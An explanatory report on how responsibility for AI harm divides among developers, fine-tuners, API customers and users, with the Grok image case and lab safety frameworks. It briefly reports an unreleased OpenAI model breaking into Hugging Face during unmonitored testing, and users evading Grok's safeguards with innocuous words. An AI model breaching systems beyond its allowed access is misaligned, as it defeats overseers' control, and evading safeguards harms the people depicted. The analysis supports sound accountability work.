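# Who is responsible for harm from AI models: developers, fine-tuners, API customers and end users

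## Who stands between a model's developer and the person harmed?

When an AI model causes harm, blame, legal duties and costs can fall on the organisations and people who train, alter, sell or use it. The hard cases mostly involve general-purpose models, which can write software, summarise a contract or hold a conversation without separate training for each task. The *developer* is the organisation that trains the original model, also called a *lab* when it works at the frontier of the technology. Several other parties may stand between the developer and the person harmed. A *fine-tuner* trains the existing model further. An *API customer* builds a product on a model it reaches through the developer's or a cloud provider's servers. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its own activity, and an *end user* gives the finished product its instructions. One company can hold several of these roles,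 and the EU AI Act uses its own legal terms for some of them.

The person harmed may not be a developer, fine-tuner, API customer or end user. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) place a "recipient" at the end of the chain, someone who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it. A job applicant rejected by an employer's screening software would be a recipient.

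### What the developer makes

A model is a network of simple processing units, and its *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. During *training*, the model attempts an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does slightly better, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The first and largest stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

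Laws usually measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations, or *FLOP*, used to train it. Epoch AI notes that the EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Regulators like this measure because they can check it, but it is a loose guide to harm. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a threshold can cover a harmless climate model and miss a misinformation bot that took little computation to train.

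*Fine-tuning* means training a working model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Fine-tuning can be much cheaper than the original training. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, generated with stronger models. The process doesn't require the fine-tuner to know how the developer made the model, or the developer to know what the fine-tuner wants it for.

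A *safeguard* is any measure that stops or detects harmful use. Some safeguards are in the model's weights, such as a trained refusal to help with weapons. These are copied along with the weights, but a fine-tuner can train them away. Other safeguards operate around the model and work only where somebody chooses to run them. They include filters on inputs and outputs, account monitoring by staff and software, and bans for customers who break the rules. Two products can therefore contain exactly the same model and differ widely in how easily a person can misuse them.

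### Five routes to the public

Suppose a lab offers one model in every way it can. In the lab's own app, the model runs on the lab's servers, and no other company stands between the lab and the end user. The lab can see the traffic, refuse requests, close accounts, and replace the model or switch it off at any time.

An API (application programming interface) lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive the answers. A travel firm might put the model behind its booking assistant. The developer still runs the model, so it keeps its power to block, correct and withdraw, but it may not know who typed the text arriving from the firm's account or what the firm did with the answer. The firm's knowledge is limited too. It writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that its software adds to whatever the end user types, but other companies along the chain may add their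 own. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias from such prompts, finds that each organisation can see only its own contribution. That seems too strong for the developer, whose servers have to process the whole text, but it fits customers and end users, who cannot see what was added further up the chain.

Some labs also host fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, and the lab trains a private variant that stays on the lab's servers. The lab can inspect the examples and shut the variant down. Repairing the variant is harder, because a fix to the original model's weights does not automatically carry over to it.

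In the fourth route, a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing, stands between the lab and the customer. Businesses can use Anthropic's Claude models through Anthropic's own API, or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, as Sacra describes. When a customer uses a cloud provider, how much the lab can see or stop depends on the two companies' agreement and how they have set up the servers.

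Last, the lab can publish the weights, which makes the model an *open-weight model*. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the file, alter it and pass it on, and the lab cannot recall it. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that many people use such models through a hosting company instead of downloading them. The host can monitor and block use, much as a lab does with a closed model, but a customer it bans can use the same model elsewhere.

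| Route | Who can see the use | Who can block it | Who can correct the model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Developer | Developer | Developer, for everyone at once | Developer |
| API | Developer sees requests; API customer sees its product and end users | Both | Developer; the customer can change only its own prompts and filters | Developer; the customer can drop it from its product |
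| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | As for the API; developer also holds the training examples | Both | Developer and fine-tuner, variant by variant | Developer |
| Resale through a cloud provider | Cloud provider and its customer; developer as far as the arrangement allows | Cloud provider and its customer; developer as far as the arrangement allows | Developer supplies a new version; cloud provider offers it | Cloud provider; developer under its contract |
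| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone, but only for their own copy | Nobody, once copies have spread |

For at least one leading lab, most revenue comes from businesses. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that about $13.1 billion of it came from enterprise customers who pay by use, rather than from individual subscribers. Some of those enterprises will be using Anthropic's own tools, so the figure does not measure API use alone, and revenue is only a rough guide to where harm arises. Still, an account of responsibility that considered only the lab's own chatbot would miss most of the business. Anthropic also books the full amount that customers pay through its cloud partners as its own revenue, including the partners'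 share, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. This accounting treatment does not settle whether Anthropic is responsible for harm that arises through a reseller.

A developer can also lose control of a model whose weights it keeps private. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models, and no "kill switch" for them, once the Pentagon has deployed them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The company had an interest in saying so, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk, and Newsday describes the filing as an attempt to debunk that label. The claim is still plausible, since a classified network that keeps out outsiders will also keep out the developer. Whoever runs the computers seems to control a model in use, and publishing the weights is one way to hand over that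 control, though the most thorough.

### Four things "responsible" can mean

Two people can agree on every cell of that table and still disagree about who is responsible, because the word has several senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts them using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: causal responsibility, role-responsibility (the tasks and duties that go with a position), legal liability and moral responsibility. For harm that passes through several companies, it helps to adapt the scheme slightly and ask who caused the harm, who could have prevented it, who had a legal duty and who has to pay. The ability to prevent harm is only one part of moral responsibility, but it is the part that changes from route to route.

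In a hypothetical case, a lab publishes a model's weights. A software firm fine-tunes the model on medical notes, which unintentionally makes it less likely to tell people to see a doctor. A pharmacy chain then puts the fine-tuned model in its app. A father asks the app about a dose for his daughter and follows the answer, and she falls ill.

Porter and colleagues suggest identifying causes with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the harm, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. Without any one of the lab's training, the firm's fine-tuning, the pharmacy's decision and the father's question, the set would not have produced the illness, so all four are causes. The test has a low threshold by design and does not show which cause matters most.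 Working that out may be slow in this case because, as Wang and colleagues argue, fine-tuning changes the product itself. Nobody can separate the lab's contribution to the pharmacy's model from the software firm's.

Judging responsibility by who could have prevented the harm gives a different answer, which depends on the date. On the day the father asked his question, the lab could do nothing, since the model ran on someone else's machines. If the lab had offered the model through an API, a filter might have caught the reply. Months earlier, though, the lab could have tested how fine-tuning affects the model's safeguards, or not released the weights.

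A party has a legal duty only where the law imposes one, regardless of its part in causing the harm. Porter and colleagues distinguish a duty of care, which requires someone to act as a reasonable person in the same job would, from an absolute duty, which applies regardless of effort or cost. The pharmacy might owe the family a duty while the lab owes none, or both might owe duties of different strictness.

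The party that pays for a harm may not be the one that caused it. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake, which lawyers call vicarious liability. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that a party can be responsible in this way without any causal contribution. (Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of legal liability, which fits ordinary cases better than vicarious liability.) In product liability, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the injured person can hold every company in the chain of sale liable, so the company that pays first may well be the one that did least to cause the harm. The companies then sort out among themselves who bears the cost.

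### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the same difficulty in government and named it the *problem of many hands*. Many officials contribute in many ways to a modern state's decisions, so it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual answers were to blame whoever was at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the collective. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He proposed judging each person by a causal criterion, whether their act or omission contributed to the outcome, and a volitional one, whether they could have done otherwise.

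Responsibility then depends largely on which excuses we accept. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) extends the argument to large organisations, including the companies behind the Gulf oil spill, and considers the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuse clears one person, it also clears the next, until nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. A lab could make the same excuse if its rivals sell an equally capable model.

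Developers may also plead ignorance, and the literature is divided on whether that excuses them. Wang and colleagues stress that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its final uses, and that foreseeability is a basic limit on legal liability. The law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone. Thompson's moral standard requires less foresight. An executive can be responsible without having predicted the particular blunder, so long as they should have known that blunders of that kind were probable. By that standard, a lab is not excused by not knowing which customer will commit fraud, since it may know that some customer will. Wang and colleagues also assign developers some responsibility, because there are few of them, they keep access to the core components, and everyone downstream depends on them.

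Writers on computing took the idea of many hands from political theory. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) traces its use in computing to Nissenbaum, who listed it as the first of four barriers to accountability in the field. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies it to the making of a single model. Even within one developer, some people frame the problem, others run the training many times, and someone picks the "best" result by a measure the group itself adopted.

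More people are involved when several companies produce a system together. Thompson's officials all worked for one government, but no single entity controls the whole AI supply chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 model providers, searched more than 13,000 public documents and found links among about 9,700 organisations, from chip makers to application builders. Private deals do not appear in such documents, so the real network is presumably denser. Cen and colleagues conclude that responsibility and liability fragment when so many organisations produce a system jointly. Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge and ability are divided along the chain. Developers know their model's limits and typical failures but not how people will use it. The companies that adapt it work closest to where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and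 less technically able. Professional users know their own purposes best but may never hear of a flaw that somebody upstream found long ago.

*The Conscience Fallacy* points out that a model combines its many contributors' work in one set of weights, so a systematic flaw reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it. The phrase "many hands" tends to obscure this. Responsibility may be spread across many parties, but the flaw is in those shared weights, and only the developer can fix it for everyone, on access routes where such a fix is possible.

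Thompson proposes assigning responsibility in advance to particular overseers with enough knowledge and independence to correct a faulty structure, so that people know whom to blame if the overseers fail. Among separate companies, responsibility is assigned by statutes, contracts and the labs' published policies, which divide it differently. Is the developer also responsible when a fine-tuner removes a safeguard, an API customer omits a filter, or an end user sets out to do harm with a product that worked as its maker intended?

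## How does a safety claim change with the point where harm is counted?

Any figure for how often a model does harm depends on whose use of the model it includes. The *accounting boundary* is the rule for which parties' uses count when someone reports a model's harm or risk. A narrow boundary includes only the developer's own app. Wider ones add API customers' products, fine-tuners' variants and the copies that strangers download. A developer can draw the boundary widely without accepting liability for everything inside it. For example, it could report the harm people do with downloaded copies and still argue, perhaps rightly, that it had no legal duty to prevent that harm.

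### The same tonne in four sets of books

Companies that report greenhouse-gas emissions face much the same choice, and many follow the GHG Protocol, a set of accounting standards that divides emissions into three "scopes". The GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* defines scope 1 as emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling the company buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in the value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the product, so a carmaker's scope 3 includes the exhaust of the cars it sells.

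The lab's own app looks like scope 1, and a downloaded copy of its model looks like scope 3. Scope 3 includes emissions from products that a company gives away, as labs often do with weights, and from other firms' processing of a half-finished product, which is close to what a fine-tuner does. The API is harder to place because the lab and its customer share control. The GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard requires companies to report scopes 1 and 2 but gives them flexibility over scope 3. A lab with the same flexibility could publish a figure for harm from its own app and leave out harm from downloaded copies.

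More than one company can record the same tonne of emissions. A power station's scope 1 emissions are also the scope 2 emissions of whoever runs an appliance on its electricity, and the scope 3 emissions of both the appliance's manufacturer and the shop that sold it. The GHG Protocol allows this overlap because each of the four can help reduce those emissions in a different way. For example, the manufacturer can design a more efficient appliance, and the shop can stock one. Because of the overlap, adding up companies' scope 3 figures doesn't give a region's total emissions.

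The alternative is to divide the tonne of emissions among the parties. Under the same rules, an investor counts only its proportional share of the emissions of a firm it invests in. These shares add up to the whole, which matters when several parties owe compensation. If a court awards a family $1 million, the payments from the lab, the software firm and the pharmacy should total $1 million, not $3 million.

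A firm's share of a harm is a poor guide to whether the firm should prevent it. Suppose a filter would cost $8,000 and prevent $10,000 of harm, and either the lab or its API customer could install it. If each counts only half the harm, neither will spend $8,000 to prevent $5,000 of harm, so nobody installs the filter. If each counts the full harm, both have a reason to install it, but they still have to coordinate, or they may each buy one and spend $16,000 in total to prevent $10,000 of harm.

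The comparison with carbon is limited because a model's harmful answers vary widely in their consequences, and someone usually has to choose to act on them. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same wherever it comes from, and a company can estimate its customers' emissions from the fuel it sells.

### One model, four routes, several failure rates

The figures in this example are invented. A lab offers one model through four routes, and in one month people send it 2,200 seriously harmful requests, such as requests for working malware. The last column shows the failure rate when the boundary includes that row's route and all those above it.

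| Route (invented figures) | Harmful requests | Answered | Failure rate on this route | Failure rate with the routes above included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1% (10 of 1,000) |
| API products | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 3% (60 of 2,000) |
| Fine-tuned versions | 100 | 60 | 60% | 5.7% (120 of 2,100) |
| Downloaded copies | 100 | 100 | 100% | 10% (220 of 2,200) |

Suppose also that people could have got 80% of the 220 answers from other companies' models. Subtracting those 176 leaves 44, or 2% of the 2,200 requests. This measures *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond a stated baseline, which here is the other companies' models.

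The lab can truthfully report 1%, 10% or 2%, depending on the question. The 1% is for a school deciding whether to let pupils use the lab's app. The 10% is for someone who wants to know how often the model, in all its forms, helps people who ask for something dangerous. The 2% is for someone who wants to know how much harder it would be for those people to get help if this model had never existed. The lab would mislead someone asking about the model as a whole by giving them the 1%, because the app supplied only 10 of the 220 answers and a report confined to it leaves out more than 95% of them.

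The boundary and the baseline are separate choices. If the 80% held on every route, the app's marginal figure would be 2 answers in 1,000, or 0.2%. That is a fiftieth of the widest figure for the same model in the same month.

A rate can also fall while harm rises. Suppose the app becomes popular and receives 10,000 harmful requests instead of 1,000, still answering 1% of them. The model now gives 310 harmful answers, up from 220, but the overall failure rate drops from 10% to 2.8% because the extra requests all came through the app, the safest route. The lab should therefore publish the counts as well as the percentage. Dividing by all requests, including harmless ones, makes any failure rate look tiny. If the app had handled a million requests in the original example, its 10 harmful answers would be 0.001% of the total.

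The table also shows that counting in full inflates totals, because more than one party can count the same answer. The lab counts 220 answers, its API customers 50, the fine-tuners 60 and the people running downloaded copies 100. These counts add up to 430, although there are only 220 answers.

A real lab could not fill in the last row. It has no logs for downloaded copies, and even in its own app it can count only the harmful requests that are detected. The GHG Protocol allows companies to start with industry averages and rough estimates where they lack measurements. A lab could do the same and report a range instead of a single number. If it reports only what it can measure, it will tend to leave out the routes where it has the least control.

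### The Grok images

A case from the winter of 2025–26 shows how much can be disputed even when the developer is close to the harm. xAI, one of Elon Musk's companies, makes the chatbot Grok. Its sister company, X Corp., owns the social network X. SpaceX has owned both companies since February 2026. In late December 2025, xAI added a button to X that let users edit pictures, including other people's. Users began turning photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images.

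The fullest account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. The report cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, of about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The commissioner took no position on the exact volume but concluded that such images were present, which the companies did not deny.

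People could use Grok through a chatbot that X Corp. offered inside X, through xAI's separate app and website, or through the @Grok account, which xAI ran and which answered people in public threads. There was no independent API customer or fine-tuner between the companies and these users, so the companies could hardly blame one for harm.

The companies blamed the users. In early January, X's safety team said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it (Ars Technica, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, 2026). Musk said the same. The companies later told the Canadian commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual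 sexualized deepfakes*, 2026).

The companies were right that users chose the victims and typed the requests, which is a reason to count the harm against the users. But it doesn't justify leaving the harm out of the companies' own accounts, unless assigning more responsibility to users leaves less for the companies. The commissioner rejected the companies' argument on similar grounds. Users supplied the prompts and pictures, but X Corp. and xAI collected them and made the editing possible with a tool they had built, hosted and offered in the course of business. He found that both companies had broken the law by failing to obtain valid consent from the people in the pictures and by using those people's personal information in a way no reasonable person would consider appropriate.

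X Corp.'s own figure shows why it matters where harm is counted. The company reported that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after users in Canada reported them. xAI gave no such count for its separate app because it had no reliable way to make one. The figures of 126 and 3 million may both be right, since the first covers only posts that users in Canada reported and X removed, while the second is an estimate of everything Grok produced worldwide in eleven days.

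X Corp. also said that its new measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner objected that it was unclear what total the company had halved. Halving would leave 1.5 million images if the total was 3 million, but 63 if it was 126. AI Forensics, another non-profit, found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from over half around the new year to nearly 10% in mid-January. That is a much steeper drop than the one X Corp. reported, but an image of someone in minimal attire does not necessarily break X's rules.

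Both companies had carried out privacy impact assessments, which are companies' own reviews of how a product could affect people's privacy. X Corp.'s assessment covered Aurora, an image model that xAI had replaced with the more capable Grok Imagine in July 2025, and X Corp. did not update the assessment until March 2026. xAI assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, which it considered just another way to reach existing services. The commissioner disagreed, because everyone who can read a thread can see a picture posted there, and most of the reported abuse had happened through @Grok. Neither assessment covered the use of Grok Imagine through @Grok, which caused most of the trouble. xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk.

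Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom, the regulator, could therefore investigate X. But Ofcom explained in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), published in February, that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. Three days later, it became a crime in Britain to create such an image or ask for one. A user who made one in the app and kept it would have committed an offence, but Ofcom could not have investigated xAI for generating it. The UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigation, which does cover xAI and the way it developed Grok.

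The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of the three annual reports X has published under that law mentions Grok. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system, and she questions the value of self-assessments if platforms can choose which services to cover. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item", which X may have believed because it had left Grok out of the assessment.

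The companies restricted the tool in stages. xAI stopped @Grok from producing sexualised images of identifiable people on 8 January and extended the restriction to the other two routes on 14 January. The next day, X said that Grok would no longer show real people undressed where that is illegal, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). Indonesia had already blocked Grok altogether by then, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Prompting Global Backlash and Regulatory Action* (2026).

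Enforcement has been slower. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to annual outside audits and quarterly reports with statistics. In a news release, the commissioner called for laws that would let the office fine companies and order them to comply. Ofcom can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide revenue, but its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open in October, with no provisional finding. That month, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The European Commission opened its investigation in January and had not reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote in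 early December.

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X Corp. and the former xAI companies (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). The company replied that users had deliberately got around those safeguards. The possible penalty in Oregon depends on how violations are counted, because state law allows up to $25,000 for each wilful violation. Oregon wants the court to count every misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic separately.

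### What an incident database can show

People outside a company rarely have its logs, so they rely on public records such as the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms drawn largely from news stories. Each entry lists separately who allegedly developed the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. Some entries count people who only typed the prompts as deployers.

The AI Incident Database's main record of the Grok images, *Incident 1329*, lists xAI, X and Grok itself as both developer and deployer. The harmed parties include X's users, the general public and two named women. *Incident 1643* concerns a woman who alleges in court filings that her stepfather used Grok to make thousands of explicit images from a childhood photograph. It lists xAI only as a developer and includes "Grok users" among the deployers. The difference makes some sense, since xAI's own account posted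 the images in public threads in the first case. But in both cases the model presumably ran on xAI's servers, and xAI could have blocked the requests.

This distinction changes which incidents a tally includes. The AI Incident Database's *xAI* page sorts incidents by the company's role in them. A researcher who counted only those where xAI was the deployer as well as the developer would include the wave of images on X but leave out the case of a photographer in Arkansas who allegedly used Grok to make abuse images from pictures of a 10-year-old client. That count might suit a study of what xAI itself published, but it would be a poor basis for a study of what people do with Grok.

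The number of entries also doesn't measure the amount of harm. The record of the images on X covers what may be millions of pictures and links to 29 news reports, while the stepfather's case has thousands of pictures and one report. Each counts as one incident, and the number of reports reflects press attention more than the number of victims. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news automatically and splits the same wave of images into several entries. Besides the one that mentions Indonesia, they include the OECD's *Grok AI Image Editing Sparks Global Outcry Over Non-Consensual Sexualized Images* (2026) and *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). Counting entries would make the harm look at least three times as large in the OECD's monitor as in the AI Incident Database's main record.

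An incident database entry occasionally includes a rate. The AI Incident Database's *Abuse survivors* page summarises a review by the investigative group Bellingcat of 31 requests on X, in which users asked Grok to unblur or identify women and children in the Epstein files. Grok allegedly generated images in 27 cases, or 87%. This figure is more informative than most claims about Grok because it has a denominator, a route (public posts on X) and dates (30 January to 5 February 2026). But the sample is small and covers one unusual kind of request, and later requests appeared to be blocked after Bellingcat contacted X. The database lists both xAI and X's users as deployers, so it counts the incident in full against each.

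Such records are good evidence that journalists or plaintiffs have reported a kind of harm, and they give a first idea of who did what, though the database marks the parties' roles as alleged. They cannot show how often a model fails, because they leave out unreported harms and don't count the requests the model refused. The database's more detailed labels also need care. For example, software classified the main cause of the images on X as "AI", although users asked for them, according to the entry's own description.

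### What a lab would have to state

An outsider checking the hypothetical lab's "1%" would need to know which version of the model it described. Companies replace models without changing the product name, and X Corp.'s assessment of Aurora was not evidence about Grok Imagine. The lab would also have to state how people accessed the model, since the same model failed 1% of the time in the app and 100% of the time in downloaded copies.

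A safety claim should include the dates when its safeguards were in place. Someone testing Grok on 10 January would have found the new block on the @Grok account but not in the separate app, which got it four days later.

A safety claim also depends on which users it covers, including whether they paid or logged in, where they lived, and how hard they tried to get harmful output. The companies told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round Grok's safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". A test that used only direct requests could have given Grok a good score in the same week.

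The baseline matters for two kinds of claim. If a lab says harm has fallen by half, it has to give the starting total. If it subtracts what people could have got from other models or tools, it has to say which ones.

The invented lab could make its claim checkable by saying that in June, version 2.1 of the model, used through the lab's own app with filters on requests and answers, answered 10 of the 1,000 seriously harmful requests that reviewers identified from logged-in adults. It would also say that the figure leaves out API products, fine-tuned versions and downloads, and that the lab subtracted nothing for help users could have got from other models. Companies using the GHG Protocol are expected to disclose and justify what they exclude from scope 3, and the lab might likewise explain that it left out downloads because it has no logs for them. An auditor with access to the app's records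 could then test the figure.

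## Which harms do the labs' safety frameworks count as their own?

The leading labs publish *frontier safety frameworks*, policies that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. In them, a lab accepts responsibility for a few very large risks, such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, before any harm has happened. The labs differ over whose use of a model they consider when assessing these risks.

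### From a threat to a release decision

A lab starts with a threat, such as a small group making a biological weapon. It works out what a model would have to do to help that group significantly, and calls that level of ability a *capability threshold*. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the lab has to add particular safeguards. Its leaders then decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

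OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

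In September 2026 OpenAI rated a model, Astra, Critical for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools and access the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, a model that reaches one needs a safety case before an external launch. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind also wants a safety case before large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

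The process ends in a decision to release or not, usually without a failure rate like the one the invented lab reported in the last section. Meta comes closest to giving one. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives an example of acceptable results on a test of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get round its refusals. A model could therefore fail up to 60% of the time against those tricks and still meet the example standard, although Meta may demand more where the model or the type of release is riskier.

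A lab can also hold back a model that its framework would let it release. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, according to its online version history (Anthropic, 2026). On 30 November, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

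These frameworks change often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The second version of Meta's framework dates from April 2026. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using that framework to rate Astra.

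OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written for regulators, explains how the company meets its obligations under California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

### Which routes to the public count

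Anthropic's main threshold for misuse covers models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the developer of such a model make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either through "their usage of product surfaces" or by stealing the model's weights.

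Anthropic does not define "product surfaces" in the main text, but the term presumably covers both the Claude app and the API, since the safeguards Anthropic planned in October 2024 were the same for both.

A lab that deliberately publishes its weights fits neither description. Someone who downloads a published model has not stolen it, and it would be odd to call a file a product surface. This makes little difference to Claude, whose weights Anthropic keeps private, but Anthropic addresses the recommendation to frontier developers in general, some of whom publish weights. If a downloadable file is a product surface, hardly any open-weight model with these abilities could pass, because users can remove its restrictions. If it isn't, the recommendation leaves out the route developers control least.

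Anthropic also does not promise to follow these recommendations unconditionally. It lists them as proposals for the whole industry, in a separate column from its own plans. For this first threshold, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include filters, vetted access and rewards for people who report ways round the safeguards. It expects to meet the proposed industry standard too, but does not guarantee it. In earlier versions, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It now argues that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace of development.

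Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months on the risks of "Anthropic's models and actions". Each report covers every model the company has publicly deployed, as well as some it uses only internally, and must assess the risk that remains after safeguards. This scope is broad in one respect, because Claude is still Anthropic's model when a travel firm uses it in a booking assistant. It is less clear whether the reports cover a version fine-tuned privately for one customer, because Anthropic might not consider that version publicly deployed.

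Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses customers' use of its models separately from the company's own use. One risk it covers is *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. For kinds of misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appear only in particular situations, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from customers' use than from its own. An account of responsibility that covers only products would therefore miss the use that Anthropic thinks carries more of this risk.

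During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No API customer, fine-tuner or end user was involved. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring during part of the training of its most capable models, which takes about 20% extra computing. Software checks every token, the small unit of text that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes.

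The existing Preparedness Framework did address internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, tentatively concludes that a High rating for cyber capabilities required safeguards against misalignment in large internal deployments. But safeguards tied to a rating help only if the lab rates the model correctly and in time. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment, so research is now treated as its own stage.

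Meta is the most explicit about routes. It rates a model's risk in a "proposed deployment context", so the same weights can receive different ratings. For a closed release, Meta considers attackers who can send any text through an API. For an open-weight release, or an API that allows fine-tuning, it considers attackers who can also train the model further.

For example, Meta tests a model's hacking ability with a set of simple challenges, allowing ten tries at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and does no harder tests for that purpose. A hypothetical model might solve 70% in each category when testers give it good tools, and 80% after they fine-tune it. Meta could offer that model through an ordinary API with a "moderate or lower" rating. For an open-weight release, the fine-tuned score would count, so Meta would have to rate the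 model "high" provisionally and hold it back until more realistic tests were done.

If Meta moves a model from closed to open release, it has to update its published risk report but does not automatically have to write a new one. Similarly, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, allowing fine-tuning or releasing weights can require a new review if the earlier one no longer fits.

### When someone else changes the model

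Where Anthropic offered fine-tuning as a product, version 2 of its RSP committed it to filter harmful material out of customers' training examples and to check that the fine-tuned model still behaved harmlessly. Both steps depend on the model being on servers Anthropic can inspect.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a forum comment that he thought nobody yet knew how to meet such commitments for models with widely available weights, since they included enforcing a usage policy and checking every fine-tuned version. He was open to other developers finding a way. A lab that took the commitment seriously would have had to keep its weights private, though the commitment did not explicitly forbid publishing them.

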